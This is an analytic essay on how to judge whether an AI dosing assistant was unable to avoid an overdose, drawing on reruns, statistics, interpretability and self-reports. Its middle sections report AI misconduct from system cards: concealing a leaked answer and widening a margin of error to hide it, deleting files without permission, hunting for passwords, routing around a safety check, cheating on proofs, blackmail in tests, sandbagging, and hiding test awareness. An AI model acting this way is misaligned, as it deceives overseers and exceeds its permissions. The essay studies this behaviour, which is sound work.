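The intervals allow for the luck of the draw. If the engineers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true error rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval, among other methods, for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. For *k* errors in *n* runs, with *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, it is:

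(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For the original prompt, *p* is 0.9 and *n* is 200, which gives 0.8925 ± 0.0419, or 85.1% to 93.4%.

The more familiar textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is unreliable when *p* is close to 0 or 1. After 200 runs without an error, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the error rate were known to be exactly zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 1.9%. The choice of formula also matters when there are few runs. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with 30 observations and a rate of 88%, where the textbook interval is 76.3% to 99.6% and the Wilson interval is 71.9% to 95.5%.

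With the instruction to write 24, the assistant made 170 errors instead of 180, a drop of 5 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is √(0.9 × 0.1/200 + 0.85 × 0.15/200), or about 3.3 points. The 95% interval for the drop (±1.96 standard errors) runs from −1.5 to 11.5 points and includes zero, so the two counts are not reliably different. The engineers haven't shown that the instruction is useless either, because a drop of 11 points would also fit the data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 90% to 85%, they would need nearly 700 runs of each version. Stating the danger in the prompt was followed by an even smaller drop, to 172 errors.

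The verdict hardly depends on whether the drop is real. Even if the instruction helps a little, the assistant still gets about 85% of the orders wrong despite having the right answer available.

### Reading the verdict

The assistant's general ability is intact, since it made only 2 errors in 200 runs with different numbers. Its specific ability is largely missing, since it orders the right dose from the original prompt only about one time in ten. These few successes look like luck, because neither the instruction nor the danger makes much difference to how often they occur.

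The instruction to write 24 is especially informative because it supplies the answer. If the assistant still writes 48, poor arithmetic can't be the reason, so something in the case must interfere with writing the order. The engineers can't identify it from the run with different numbers, because they changed several figures at once. They would have to change the figures one at a time, and remove any old prescription for 48 mg in a separate run.

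The check, by contrast, reduces the error rate by 85 percentage points, with an interval of about 80 to 90, so a workaround exists. But if the hospital's software did not offer it that day, "could not" is the best of the four verdicts for the original order. The hospital should add the check now but not rely on it alone, because the assistant would still get about one in twenty such orders wrong.

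Another hospital's assistant might also order 48 mg in 180 of 200 runs with the original prompt, but in only 6 of 200 (an interval of 1.4% to 6.4%) once the prompt includes a sentence stating the danger. This assistant can order 24 mg from the same record, and does so when told what is at stake. The danger was there all along, so the extra sentence only drew attention to it. The verdict is much closer to "could but did not", and the remedy is to add one sentence to the standing instructions.

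The wording of the warning affects what the test can show. "An overdose could kill this patient" gives the assistant a reason to be careful, but "48 mg could kill this patient" also reveals the mistake. If the assistant does better only with the second warning, it may be reacting to the hint rather than the danger.

### What experiments have found about models' control

A model can control one part of its output much better than another. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six reasoning models 300 questions, each with an instruction such as a word limit or a required language. On average, the models followed the instruction 57.3% of the time when it applied to the final answer and 15.6% of the time when it applied to the reasoning trace. The model that did best on final answers followed 78.7% of the instructions there and 25.0% in its reasoning trace.

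Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, found that models follow instructions far better in their final answers than in their chains of thought. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, agree that control over reasoning is limited, but find that the low scores partly reflect how researchers set up the tests. The scores are therefore better evidence of what models do under those conditions than of what they can do.

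In the dosing case, the engineers should therefore test the order itself. If a developer shows only that the assistant lays out its working as instructed, that is little evidence that it puts the right figure in the order.

*When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and found that explicit reasoning can make them worse at following instructions. The engineers should therefore test longer reasoning as a separate condition before anyone recommends it as a way to reduce an assistant's mistakes.

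Models are also poor at noticing their errors as they make them. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports that the confidence models state while solving a problem rarely reflects a mistake. In a further experiment, the researchers cut off solutions just after an error and inserted different levels of confidence, and the models responded to the inserted uncertainty when they continued. So the check in the dosing case probably works because the software imposes it. If the assistant had to decide when to check, it would probably send many of the wrong orders without checking.

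A failure may also come from one missing step. *STaD* (2026) gave models the intermediate steps of problems they had failed, and many of the failures disappeared. According to the paper, this shows that the original failure came from a gap in the reasoning, and supplying the steps does not make the models more capable. The dosing assistant is different, because it fails even when given the final answer.

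### Inability and poor elicitation

Elicitation means getting a system to show an ability that it has. If the assistant repeatedly gets the order right without a hint, it has the ability. If it keeps getting the order wrong, the engineers know only that nothing they tried brought the ability out. Running a badly written prompt two hundred times measures the effect of that prompt precisely, but it doesn't show that a better prompt would fail too.

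The form of a question alone can make a model look incapable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) initially attributed a drop of 3.0 percentage points on common-sense questions to its training, because the drop appeared in all 12 trained models. When a second test used the same 300 questions but required only the letter of the answer, the trained models came out 1.7 points ahead, and the paper withdrew the claim. But on logic questions, the letter-only format reduced the untrained model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

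A prompt intended to help can also make a system look worse than it is. *Caliper* (2026) tested models on questions about cause and effect. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 63.2% when asked directly but 16.8% when the prompt told it to reason in a set way. With that prompt, 70.1% of its answers were invalid, so the lower score is weak evidence about whether it could reason about causes. In the dosing case, the engineers should count a blank or garbled order separately from an order for 48 mg. *Caliper* also limits its main conclusion to ordinary prompting without examples, and makes no claim about what further training or better prompts might achieve. A report on the dosing assistant should likewise state which prompts the engineers tried.

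Macar and colleagues found that some interventions are much weaker than they appear. They studied a test in which models acting as a company's AI system sometimes use blackmail. Adding handwritten sentences to the reasoning, such as objections to the plan, changed the models' decisions very little. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated itself in that context worked far better, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. An engineer who had tried only the handwritten sentences might have concluded that reasons could not change the model's decisions.

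Before concluding that the assistant could not order 24 mg, the engineers should try several wordings and formats, prompts with worked examples, and prompts written by people who know the system well. They should decide beforehand what will count as success. If they test 20 useless changes at the 95% level, at least one will probably seem to work by chance.

But stronger elicitation doesn't always change the verdict. Suppose the assistant gets the order right only with a prompt that took specialists a month to write. The nurse had no such prompt, so the assistant would still have lacked the specific ability to get the original order right. The specialists' success matters mainly for judging what the developer could have done.

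### Systems that recognise a test

According to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), the most advanced models often recognise tests and may behave differently when they believe someone is watching. If they do, their behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, measures this recognition by counting how often a model mentions a test without prompting and by asking models to tell test sessions from real ones.

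Williams and colleagues used the second method on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Separate runs of the model read complete sessions and classified each as a test or as real use. They classified between 98.9% and 100% of the sessions from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. When the researchers regenerated only the last reply of real conversations, the rate was close to 5.38%. These figures show how recognisable the tests were, but don't prove that the model behaved differently because it recognised them.

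Reruns of a real case therefore have an advantage over invented tests. In the dosing case, the error also appears in 90% of reruns of the original prompt, so the assistant can't be suppressing it much during testing. The finding of only 2 errors in 200 with different numbers is less reliable. If those records look artificial, the assistant may have made fewer errors with them than it would on the ward. The engineers could instead use real records from other patients, with identifying details removed.

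They can also check whether the assistant is more likely to mention being tested in the reruns than in ordinary use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison for a developer's own model and finds rates similar to ordinary use in most of the safety tests, but a higher rate in the one where users try to talk the model out of its restrictions. The method misses cases where the model recognises a test but does not say so.

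### Deliberate underperformance

A system might also have an ability and not show it. Researchers call this sandbagging and study it by training models to give worse answers under certain conditions. In these models, a low score is no evidence that the ability is missing. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes further training on a few correct examples as an effective way to recover the hidden ability.

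If a little training of this kind immediately restored the dosing assistant's performance, that would suggest the assistant already had the ability, though it wouldn't be proof, because training can also teach a system something new. Nothing in the constructed figures points to sandbagging. The assistant does well on the same kind of task with other numbers and corrects most of its wrong orders when it can check them, so interference from something in the record is the simpler explanation.

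### A rerun that no longer matches the incident

Companies change their models and the software around them, sometimes without understanding the effects. Ezell and colleagues describe an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 that made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI later said that the changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem together. A system's behaviour can also change while the model stays the same. In May 2025, a change to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up a political topic in unrelated conversations.

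Small differences between the rerun and the original system can also cause large errors. Williams and colleagues used reruns to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release. In one type of misbehaviour, the model used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases of this per 100,000 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the error to differences between the rerun and the live system, and suspect that the main difference was the software that generated the replies.

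The engineers should therefore check whether the reruns reproduce the original error before interpreting the other results. If none of 200 reruns gives 48 mg, the overdose may have been a rare accident, or the engineers may be testing a different system. Suppose the developer repaired the assistant the day after the overdose and gave the engineers the new version. They would find almost no errors and might conclude that the original order was bad luck, even though the old version would have got it wrong nine times out of ten. To rule out this mistake, they need the version number from the day of the overdose and a log of every change since.

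## Inspecting the system's internals and its own account

Reruns can show how often the dosing assistant orders 48 mg and which changes to the case affect that rate, but they reveal much less about what happened inside the assistant when it wrote the order. It might have copied an old prescription, learned a wrong answer in training, or treated 48 mg as the correct dose all along, and each of these could produce the same 180 errors in 200 runs. Investigators try to distinguish these causes by examining training records, reasoning text and the model's internal computations.

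The best-documented example happens to involve the same two numbers as the dosing case.

### Answer thrashing

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, includes a transcript from training in which the model had to find the area of a triangle. It reached the equation −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, but gave the answer as 48. It went back, got 24 again, and wrote 48 again. It wrote that it was doing this by accident, and later that a demon had possessed it. In its final answer, the model correctly derived S = 24 and then, on the next line, gave the area as 48 cm².

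Anthropic calls it "answer thrashing" when a model's reasoning swings between two candidate answers, often with expressions of distress. In the triangle case, the cause seems to have been a mistake in the training data. During this kind of training, software compares the model's answer with a stored answer, called a label, and rewards a match. The label for this problem was 48, so training rewarded the wrong answer more than the right one.

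Rewarding a model for answering 48 to the triangle problem may teach it only to associate that problem with 48, not to do bad algebra. Training makes whatever led to the reward more likely, and the association may be the simplest thing to learn. Thousands of other problems reward correct algebra, so when the triangle problem comes up again, the model can have both a sound method that gives 24 and a learned association that gives 48.

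Anthropic often saw thrashing where a label was wrong. It did not see distress of this kind in ordinary pilot use, and does not expect it to occur much outside training. So the transcript is evidence that a model can compute one answer and give another, but not that this commonly causes errors in hospitals.

### How Anthropic traced the 48

At each token, a language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. Individual numbers rarely have an obvious meaning, so researchers look for features, which are patterns in the activations that tend to occur with a particular concept. One way to find them is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations by combining a few patterns at a time from a large set. Researchers then label each pattern based on the texts in which it is strongest and the tokens it makes more likely. For example,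 Anthropic identified one feature as representing Russia, partly because it raises the probability of "Russia" and "Moscow".

An attribution graph shows how a model's features influenced one another and the output on a particular text. Anthropic computed a graph for the answer 48 and traced the answer back to a feature it labelled "say 48". This feature was already active while the model was processing the problem statement, before it had done any algebra, so an arithmetic slip is an unlikely explanation for the answer.

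Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained further to describe the activations at one token in words. For a token in the triangle problem, it produced "the standard answer is 48". The two tools and the label all suggest that the model had memorised a wrong answer.

The three pieces of evidence aren't equally strong. Anyone with the training data can check the wrong label. The graph depends on how well its features capture the model's computations and on whether people have named those features correctly. Anthropic made the oracle from an early snapshot of Opus 4.6. If that snapshot had already learned the wrong answer, the oracle might have recognised the problem from the activations and supplied 48 from its own memory.

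Oracles can also invent details. Anthropic applied the oracle to the end of the first line of a rhyme about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The oracle predicted that the next line would mention a rabbit, even though it received the activations at only one token. It also suggested that the text was informal internet writing from about 2015 to 2020, for which the line gives no evidence. Anthropic later renamed the method "activation verbalizer". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview warns that such descriptions may be partly made up, but treats a concept that keeps appearing, especially at several tokens, as solid evidence.

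The most direct check would be to suppress the "say 48" feature and run the problem again. If the model then answered 24 nearly every time, the feature would be a cause of the error, not just a sign of it.

The transcript shows repeated attempts to correct the error within one response, which behavioural tests of the dosing assistant lack. The model computed the right answer, wrote that 48 was wrong, and wrote 48 again. In Brink and Nelkin's terms, this looks like intact cognitive competence with a defect in volitional competence, much as in the case of Phineas Gage. But one transcript can't establish an incapacity by itself, because it doesn't give a success rate.

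### How often it happens, and what else causes it

Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of Claude Mythos Preview's training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6's training. This implies a rate of about one transcript in 3,000 for Opus 4.6.

In most of the cases from Mythos Preview, the model recovered and completed its task or gave the user the right answer. Occasionally it gave up and returned something empty, such as a blank list. So thrashing usually leaves the model with partial control, and whether it recovers may depend on how much it can write before its answer takes effect. The dosing assistant could write 48 repeatedly in its working without hurting anyone, but writing it once in the order is enough to cause harm.

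Anthropic had attributed thrashing to wrong labels, but later found that it also occurred in Mythos Preview with ordinary items such as variable names in code. Anthropic now thinks that memorising any sequence can cause thrashing, whether or not the sequence is an answer. An investigator who searches the training data for a wrong dose and finds none therefore hasn't ruled out this kind of interference, because a familiar run of text in which 48 follows a certain drug name might be enough to cause it.

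Anthropic's later monitoring of training used broader categories. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, tracks general frustration, sustained uncertainty and angry outbursts. Mythos 5 had more outbursts than the earlier Opus 4.8 but less sustained uncertainty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses similar categories and counts uncertainty as sustained when a model commits to an answer and reverses itself at least ten times. Sustained uncertainty never appeared in more than 4% of the transcripts sampled during Opus 5's training, but it appeared in more than 10% early in Opus 4.8's.

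These percentages are not rates of thrashing, as one of the Opus 5 transcripts shows. The model was working on a probability problem and had found two defensible answers, 1/3 and 2/5. It changed its mind 30 times, often in capital letters, before choosing one. The transcript reads much like the triangle one, but here the model's reasoning had not settled which answer was right, whereas in the triangle case it had and the output contradicted it. If the dosing assistant's working wavers between 24 and 48, the judge should first find out whether the record was ambiguous, perhaps because it listed two weights for the patient.

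### Emotion signals and what they cause

Some of the thrashing transcripts sound like a person losing control, and in Opus 4.6 Anthropic found a feature for panic and anxiety that was active during thrashing. The feature alone can't identify a case of thrashing, because it was also active in many long stretches of reasoning with no expressed distress. Anthropic estimates that it was meaningfully active in about 0.5% of training episodes, which is some fifteen times as often as thrashing by the estimates above.

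Anthropic used emotion vectors to study thrashing in Mythos Preview. Researchers make an emotion vector by finding what distinguishes a model's activations on stories about characters who feel a particular emotion from its activations on other stories. The vector measures how strongly the model represents the concept of that emotion, which doesn't show that the model feels anything. Anthropic averaged these measurements over 40 examples of thrashing. The measurements for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high during the thrashing, and fell when it recovered. Those for "safe", "content" and "calm" did the opposite.

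The timing suggests that the emotion signals were a response to the error. If outrage had caused the first wrong answer, the signal would probably have risen before it. The signals might still prolong the thrashing once it has begun, but an average over 40 transcripts can't establish that. They might also just reflect the angry text the model was producing.

Researchers test whether an internal state affects behaviour by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs and seeing what changes. Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation made it more likely to blackmail someone in a test and to cheat on programming tasks, while steering it towards calm made both less likely.

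The results for Mythos Preview complicate this. Anthropic took real programming sessions in which an earlier version of the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting a colleague's work. It cut each session off just before the destructive step and had the model continue from there many times. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" made it deliberate more and do less damage. Without steering, destructive steps also tended to follow higher positive and lower negative emotion signals.

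Mythos Preview sometimes cheated after its signal for desperation had risen. In one episode, someone asked it to prove an inequality that was unprovable as stated. The signal rose as its attempts failed, and dropped when it settled for proving a trivial special case, which it then reworked 56 times. In another, a tool returned no output, and the model tried 847 times to get around the problem while the signal gradually rose. Desperation and bad conduct occurred together in these episodes, which doesn't show that one caused the other, although Anthropic notes that the episodes resemble what it had found in Sonnet 4.5.

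Distress does not always make a model lose control. The effect seems to depend on the task, and perhaps on whether distress leads the model to stop and think or to look for a way out.

How much an investigator strengthens or weakens a feature also matters. In one session, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for passwords it had not been given. Moderately strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching because the model more often flagged the task as unsafe and refused. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model did the job by ordinary means. An investigator who tried only one strength in one direction could easily misunderstand what the feature does.

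Morse insists that a cause is not an excuse, so even a clear steering effect is not enough to excuse the behavior. A relaxed model that deletes files because it deliberates less resembles a relaxed nurse who doesn't check the dose, which people usually call careless. Showing a loss of self-control would require evidence that the state also stops the model from responding to reasons.

Engineers could test this by combining steering with the reruns described earlier. Suppose an assistant normally gets 20 of 200 orders wrong, and 100 wrong when the engineers steer it towards frustration. They then keep the steering on and add a sentence about the danger to the patient. If the errors fall to 24, frustration causes mistakes but the assistant still responds to a good reason, so its control is mostly intact. If the errors stay near 100, the case for diminished control is much stronger. They would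 also have to check that frustration reached a similar strength on the day of the overdose, because steering can push a state beyond anything that occurs naturally.

Thrashing is the better candidate for a loss of self-control because the model's own corrections give it a reason to write 24, but they fail. The emotion findings are mainly evidence about causes.

### What the system had represented, and when

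Inspection may be most useful for showing what a model represented at each moment. During testing, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported the results of its tools. In one case, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a math problem, but the model reported that the tool had returned 491, which was the correct answer. Features connected with deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model was lying.

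The attribution graph suggested a less sinister explanation, in which the model had already worked out 491 while processing the question. When it reported the tool's result, a mechanism drawing on the tool's 492 competed with one drawing on the earlier 491, and the second prevailed. The deception features became active only on the tokens after the false report, and the oracle's descriptions of those tokens also mentioned deception. When Anthropic had the model write the user's next message, it produced doubts such as "are you sure?"

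Anthropic concludes that the false report was not a deliberate lie, but that the model recognised afterwards that it was misleading. Someone who searched the transcript for deception features without checking when they appeared would have found them and probably inferred a bad motive.

A case from Mythos Preview began just as innocently but ended differently. The model had been told not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that this was an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information activated strongly. The model submitted the leaked figure without mentioning the leak, and widened its reported margin of error to make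 the result look less suspicious. Anthropic saw this behavior only in earlier versions of the model.

Austin complained that the court in the Finney case never made clear which event it was excusing. A judge could make the same mistake here by giving one verdict on the whole episode, since the search seems accidental but the concealment doesn't. In the dosing case, if a feature for "mistake" becomes active just after the assistant has sent the order, that might be evidence that the assistant could have alerted the nurse, but it isn't evidence that the assistant represented the order as wrong while writing it.

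Features are still an uncertain guide to motive. In another session, after a safety check stopped Mythos Preview from putting a dangerous setting in a script, the model planned to have the user add the setting later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active as it wrote this plan, but the verbalizer's descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking the fact that the model was getting round a check, not as showing that the model represented this as wrong.

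### The system's own account

In the triangle transcript, the model wrote that its fingers were possessed. It has no fingers, and presumably took the phrase from people who write about typing errors. But its report that it kept writing 48 was accurate, because the 48s were in the text it could process. The text did not contain the cause of the repetition.

Anthropic later interviewed three instances (separate runs) of Opus 4.6, and one described thrashing as "knowing what's right, being unable to act on it". This matches the technical findings well but isn't independent support for them, because Anthropic gave some of the instances the published constitution, drafts of the system card, or both, and the model has no lasting memory of its training episodes. The answer is best read as an interpretation of a case the model had been told about, and any well-informed reader could have offered the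 same one.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey tested whether models can report on their internal states. He added the vector for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Because he had chosen the concept, he could check the answer. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, detected and named the concept in only about 20% of trials under the best conditions.

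In another experiment, closer to the dosing case, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually answered that it was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the word appeared, they were more likely to accept the word as intended and sometimes made up a reason for it. Their answers therefore depended partly on their earlier internal states, which researchers could manipulate to produce a false claim of intention.

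This makes the triangle transcript more puzzling. A "say 48" feature was active from the start, which in Lindsey's experiment might have led the model to claim the 48 as its own, but here the model wrote that the 48 was an accident. The correct algebra on the page probably outweighed whatever access the model had to the feature. If so, the model concluded "by accident" from the visible text, and the judge learns little from it beyond what the text already showed.

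Training also shapes what models write about themselves. When asked about its experiences, Mythos Preview often replies that it can't be certain what it is. Anthropic used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to an output, and found that such replies could often be traced to training data about this uncertainty. The replies varied and also drew on other data, so Anthropic doesn't regard them as mere recitation. But a model with similar training could write such replies regardless of what was happening inside it.

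*Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare*, an outside critique, argues that another Claude model answers questions about its welfare as if it had been trained in how to answer them. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi worries that the model's good results may partly reflect skill at giving the right answers to test questions.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 repeatedly asked people to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states, and that Opus 5 often adds that it can't fully distinguish disagreeing with something from having learned to say that it disagrees. This is sensible advice, but training may have produced these doubts too, so they are no reason to trust the rest of what these models write about themselves.

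Consistency in a model's self-reports is weak evidence that they are accurate, and comparing them with its behaviour is a better check. Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation, conducted 259 interviews with two early versions of Mythos Preview and also ran automated tests. According to Anthropic's published summary, the model was largely consistent in reporting which tasks it preferred, but among harmless tasks these reports only weakly predicted which ones it chose. For instance, it tended to report a preference for creative and complex tasks without choosing them over concrete and simple ones.

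If the dosing assistant writes "I cannot help it", that claim deserves almost no weight as evidence of incapacity unless someone tests it. The assistant may have no record of the incident, and its training may have rewarded apologies, excuses or confident denials. A defendant who claims that he could not resist an impulse has an obvious interest in the answer, but he at least remembers the incident.

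Engineers can still use the assistant's own account to decide what to test. Suppose they take 100 records, on 20 of which the assistant usually orders the wrong dose, and ask it beforehand to pick the 20 on which it will fail. Random picks would include about 4 of the real failures (20% of 20). If the assistant correctly picks 16, it has useful information about its own reliability. The engineers should then give the same task to a different model. If that model also correctly picks 16, the records probably look difficult, and the assistant's success isn't evidence that it has access to its own workings. If the other model correctly picks only 5, the assistant's statements about what it can't do deserve more attention.

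### Whether the reasoning trace reflects the process

The reasoning trace is the easiest internal evidence to obtain and to overrate. A trace is faithful if it reflects the computations that led to the output. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested faithfulness by adding hints about the answer to questions. When a hint had evidently changed a model's answer, they checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are now old, so these percentages may not apply to current ones.

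More recent models also leave things out. Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview internally represented being tested in 7.6% of its turns in simulated conversations, and in most of these turns the model wrote nothing about being tested. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. This measurement relies on the activation verbalizer, so some of the signs may be false. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each transcript of a blackmail test and counted the transcript as positive if the oracle's description of any one token suggested awareness of a test. The rate was very high, perhaps partly because that criterion is easy to meet.

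Reasoning traces may also be getting harder to use. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning text as denser and heavier in jargon than that of earlier models.

But traces do seem to affect what the model does next. In the experiments on destructive actions, Anthropic found that deliberating in the trace generally made such actions less likely. The triangle trace is also accurate, though incomplete. It shows the algebra that gave 24 and the conflict with 48, and omits only the memorised answer that caused the conflict.

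The same applies to the dosing assistant's trace. The "24" in it is good evidence that the right figure was available when the assistant wrote the order. But if the trace doesn't mention an old prescription for 48 mg, that is very weak evidence that the prescription didn't influence the order.

### What each kind of inspection can establish

Reruns measure ability more directly than any kind of inspection does. Inspection is more useful for explaining a failure that reruns have already measured, and for examining knowledge and motive, which reruns reveal little about. In the table, "knowledge" means only that the model had represented some information, and "motive" means whatever goal or consideration influenced the output.

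| Evidence | Ability | Knowledge | Motive | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and labels | Can explain why a wrong answer competes with the right one | Shows what the model could have learned | Shows what training rewarded | The model may not have learned it, and other data may matter more |
| Features and emotion vectors | Weak alone | Can show that a concept was active, and when | Suggestive at best | Wrong names, and concepts that merely reflect the text |
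| Attribution graph | Can identify what interfered with the right answer | Can show that the right answer was available | Can undercut a suspicion of deceit | Covers one output, and may miss part of the computation |
| Activation oracle | Weak alone | Useful if the same concept appears at several tokens | Suggests ideas to test | Invented details, and the oracle's own memory |
| Steering | Good if combined with reruns | Weak | Can show that a state influences conduct | Unnatural strengths, and effects that reverse |
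| Reasoning trace | Can show which step failed | Good for what it contains, poor for what it omits | Weak unless other evidence agrees | Omissions, and reasons that had no influence |
| The system's own account | Almost none until someone tests it | Limited | Very weak | Training, leading questions, and inference from visible text |

Everything here except the trace and the system's own account usually requires access that only the developer can give.

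If the engineers had that access, their most convincing finding about the dosing assistant would be one supported by several methods that fail in different ways. Suppose an attribution graph traced the 48 to an old prescription in the record, suppressing the features involved reduced the wrong orders from 180 in 200 to 6, and deleting the prescription reduced them to 5. The engineers could then hardly doubt that the prescription took away the assistant's specific ability to order 24 mg, even if the assistant's own explanation was a typing error.

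## Deciding when inspection is missing or inconclusive

Engineers can investigate the dosing error only if somebody kept the evidence. Suppose the developer replaced the assistant's model a week after the overdose and deleted the old version. The hospital still has the patient's record, the working and the order, but the developer won't let outsiders examine any model's internals. The judge still has to reach a verdict, even though the engineers can only test the nearest surviving version, which may not behave like the one that ordered 48 mg.

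### Weighing what is left

The standard way to combine uncertain evidence is Bayes' theorem. It starts from a prior probability, which here is how likely the judge thinks incapacity is before considering the evidence in this case. Each piece of evidence then has a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of seeing that evidence if the assistant was unable to order 24 mg, divided by the probability of seeing it if the assistant was able to. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

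odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The figures here are invented. Investigators have explained ten comparable errors, three of which the system could not have avoided. The prior probability of incapacity is therefore 0.3, and the odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. In tests, the surviving version has a high error rate that instructions barely reduce. The judge expects results like these in 60% of cases of incapacity and 10% of other cases, a ratio of 6. Multiplying the odds by 6 gives 2.57, or a probability of 0.72.

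The hundreds of test runs do not justify a ratio higher than 6, because every run used the same substitute version. Another thousand runs would measure that version's error rate more precisely without making it any more likely to match the original.

The assistant has also written "I could not help it". The judge guesses that it would write this in 60% of cases where it was true and 50% where it was false, so this untested claim gets a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. This raises the odds to 3.09 and the probability to about 0.755.

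### What each mistake would cost

The assistant is probably exempt from blame, so the verdict matters mainly for people, such as the engineer who wrote its standing instructions. If no instruction could have made it order 24 mg based on this record, she has an excuse for not writing a better one.

The judge could wrongly excuse her when a better instruction would have worked, or wrongly blame her when no instruction would have. Suppose the judge thinks a wrong excuse is three times as bad as wrong blame, because other developers would learn that they needn't test their instructions. If *p* is the probability of incapacity, blaming her has an expected loss of *p*, and excusing her has an expected loss of 3(1 − *p*). Excusing her is better only if *p* is above 0.75.

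At 0.755, the judge should excuse her, but tiny changes to the inputs reverse the verdict:

| Input changed | Probability of incapacity | Needed to excuse | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.755 | 0.750 | Excuse |
| Self-report has a ratio of 1.1, not 1.2 | 0.739 | 0.750 | Do not excuse |
| Prior is 0.29, not 0.30 | 0.746 | 0.750 | Do not excuse |
| A wrong excuse costs 3.1 times as much, not 3 | 0.755 | 0.756 | Do not excuse |

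Nobody knows any of these inputs that precisely. The excuse also depends entirely on the self-report, the weakest evidence in the case, since the tests alone give only 0.72. The case is therefore too close to call, but the judge can still use the calculation to see which missing evidence would matter most. If someone found a copy of the original version, one set of reruns could easily outweigh all the other evidence.

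Other decisions about the same overdose are much less sensitive, because the relative harm of the possible mistakes is different. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If a wrong conviction is ten times as bad as a wrong acquittal, a criminal court should accept the engineer's excuse whenever the probability of incapacity is above 1/11, or about 0.09. The hospital has to decide whether to stop the assistant from ordering for similar patients. If trusting an incapable assistant is three times as bad as restricting a capable one, the hospital should restrict it whenever that probability is above 0.25. Since 0.72 is above both thresholds, the court and the hospital can decide without the self-report.

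### Evidence that is not independent

The judge may multiply likelihood ratios only if each one takes the earlier evidence into account. If the engineers showed the assistant their test results before asking for its explanation, the assistant might write "I could not help it" just as often whether or not this was true. The explanation's likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the probability would stay at 0.72.

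Counting the same evidence twice can make weak evidence look strong. If two experts write separate reports on the same test runs, a careless judge might multiply 6 by 6 and get a probability of 0.94, when the second report should have left it at 0.72. The same error can arise from asking the assistant one question ten times. Ten answers with a ratio of 1.2 each would give a combined ratio of 6.2 if they were independent, slightly more than the tests, but the same training probably shaped all ten. Judge Gee's two main authorities in *Lyons* had the same weakness because they shared an author.

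### Opaque machines and opaque people

If evidence about AI systems often runs out like this, legal tests designed for people may not work for them. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argues that several of American law's tests fail when a system is a black box, meaning that even its creators may be unable to tell how it reaches its decisions. He distinguishes three kinds of intent that a court may have to find:

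- *Effect intent* is the intention to bring about a prohibited result, such as manipulating a market. A firm that cannot predict what its trading program will do may not intend the result.
- *Basis intent* concerns the reasons for an act. A court cannot assess those reasons if the program that made the decision cannot communicate them.
- *Gatekeeping intent* determines whether a claim can proceed at all. For example, some claims of unconstitutional discrimination require proof that the discrimination was intentional.

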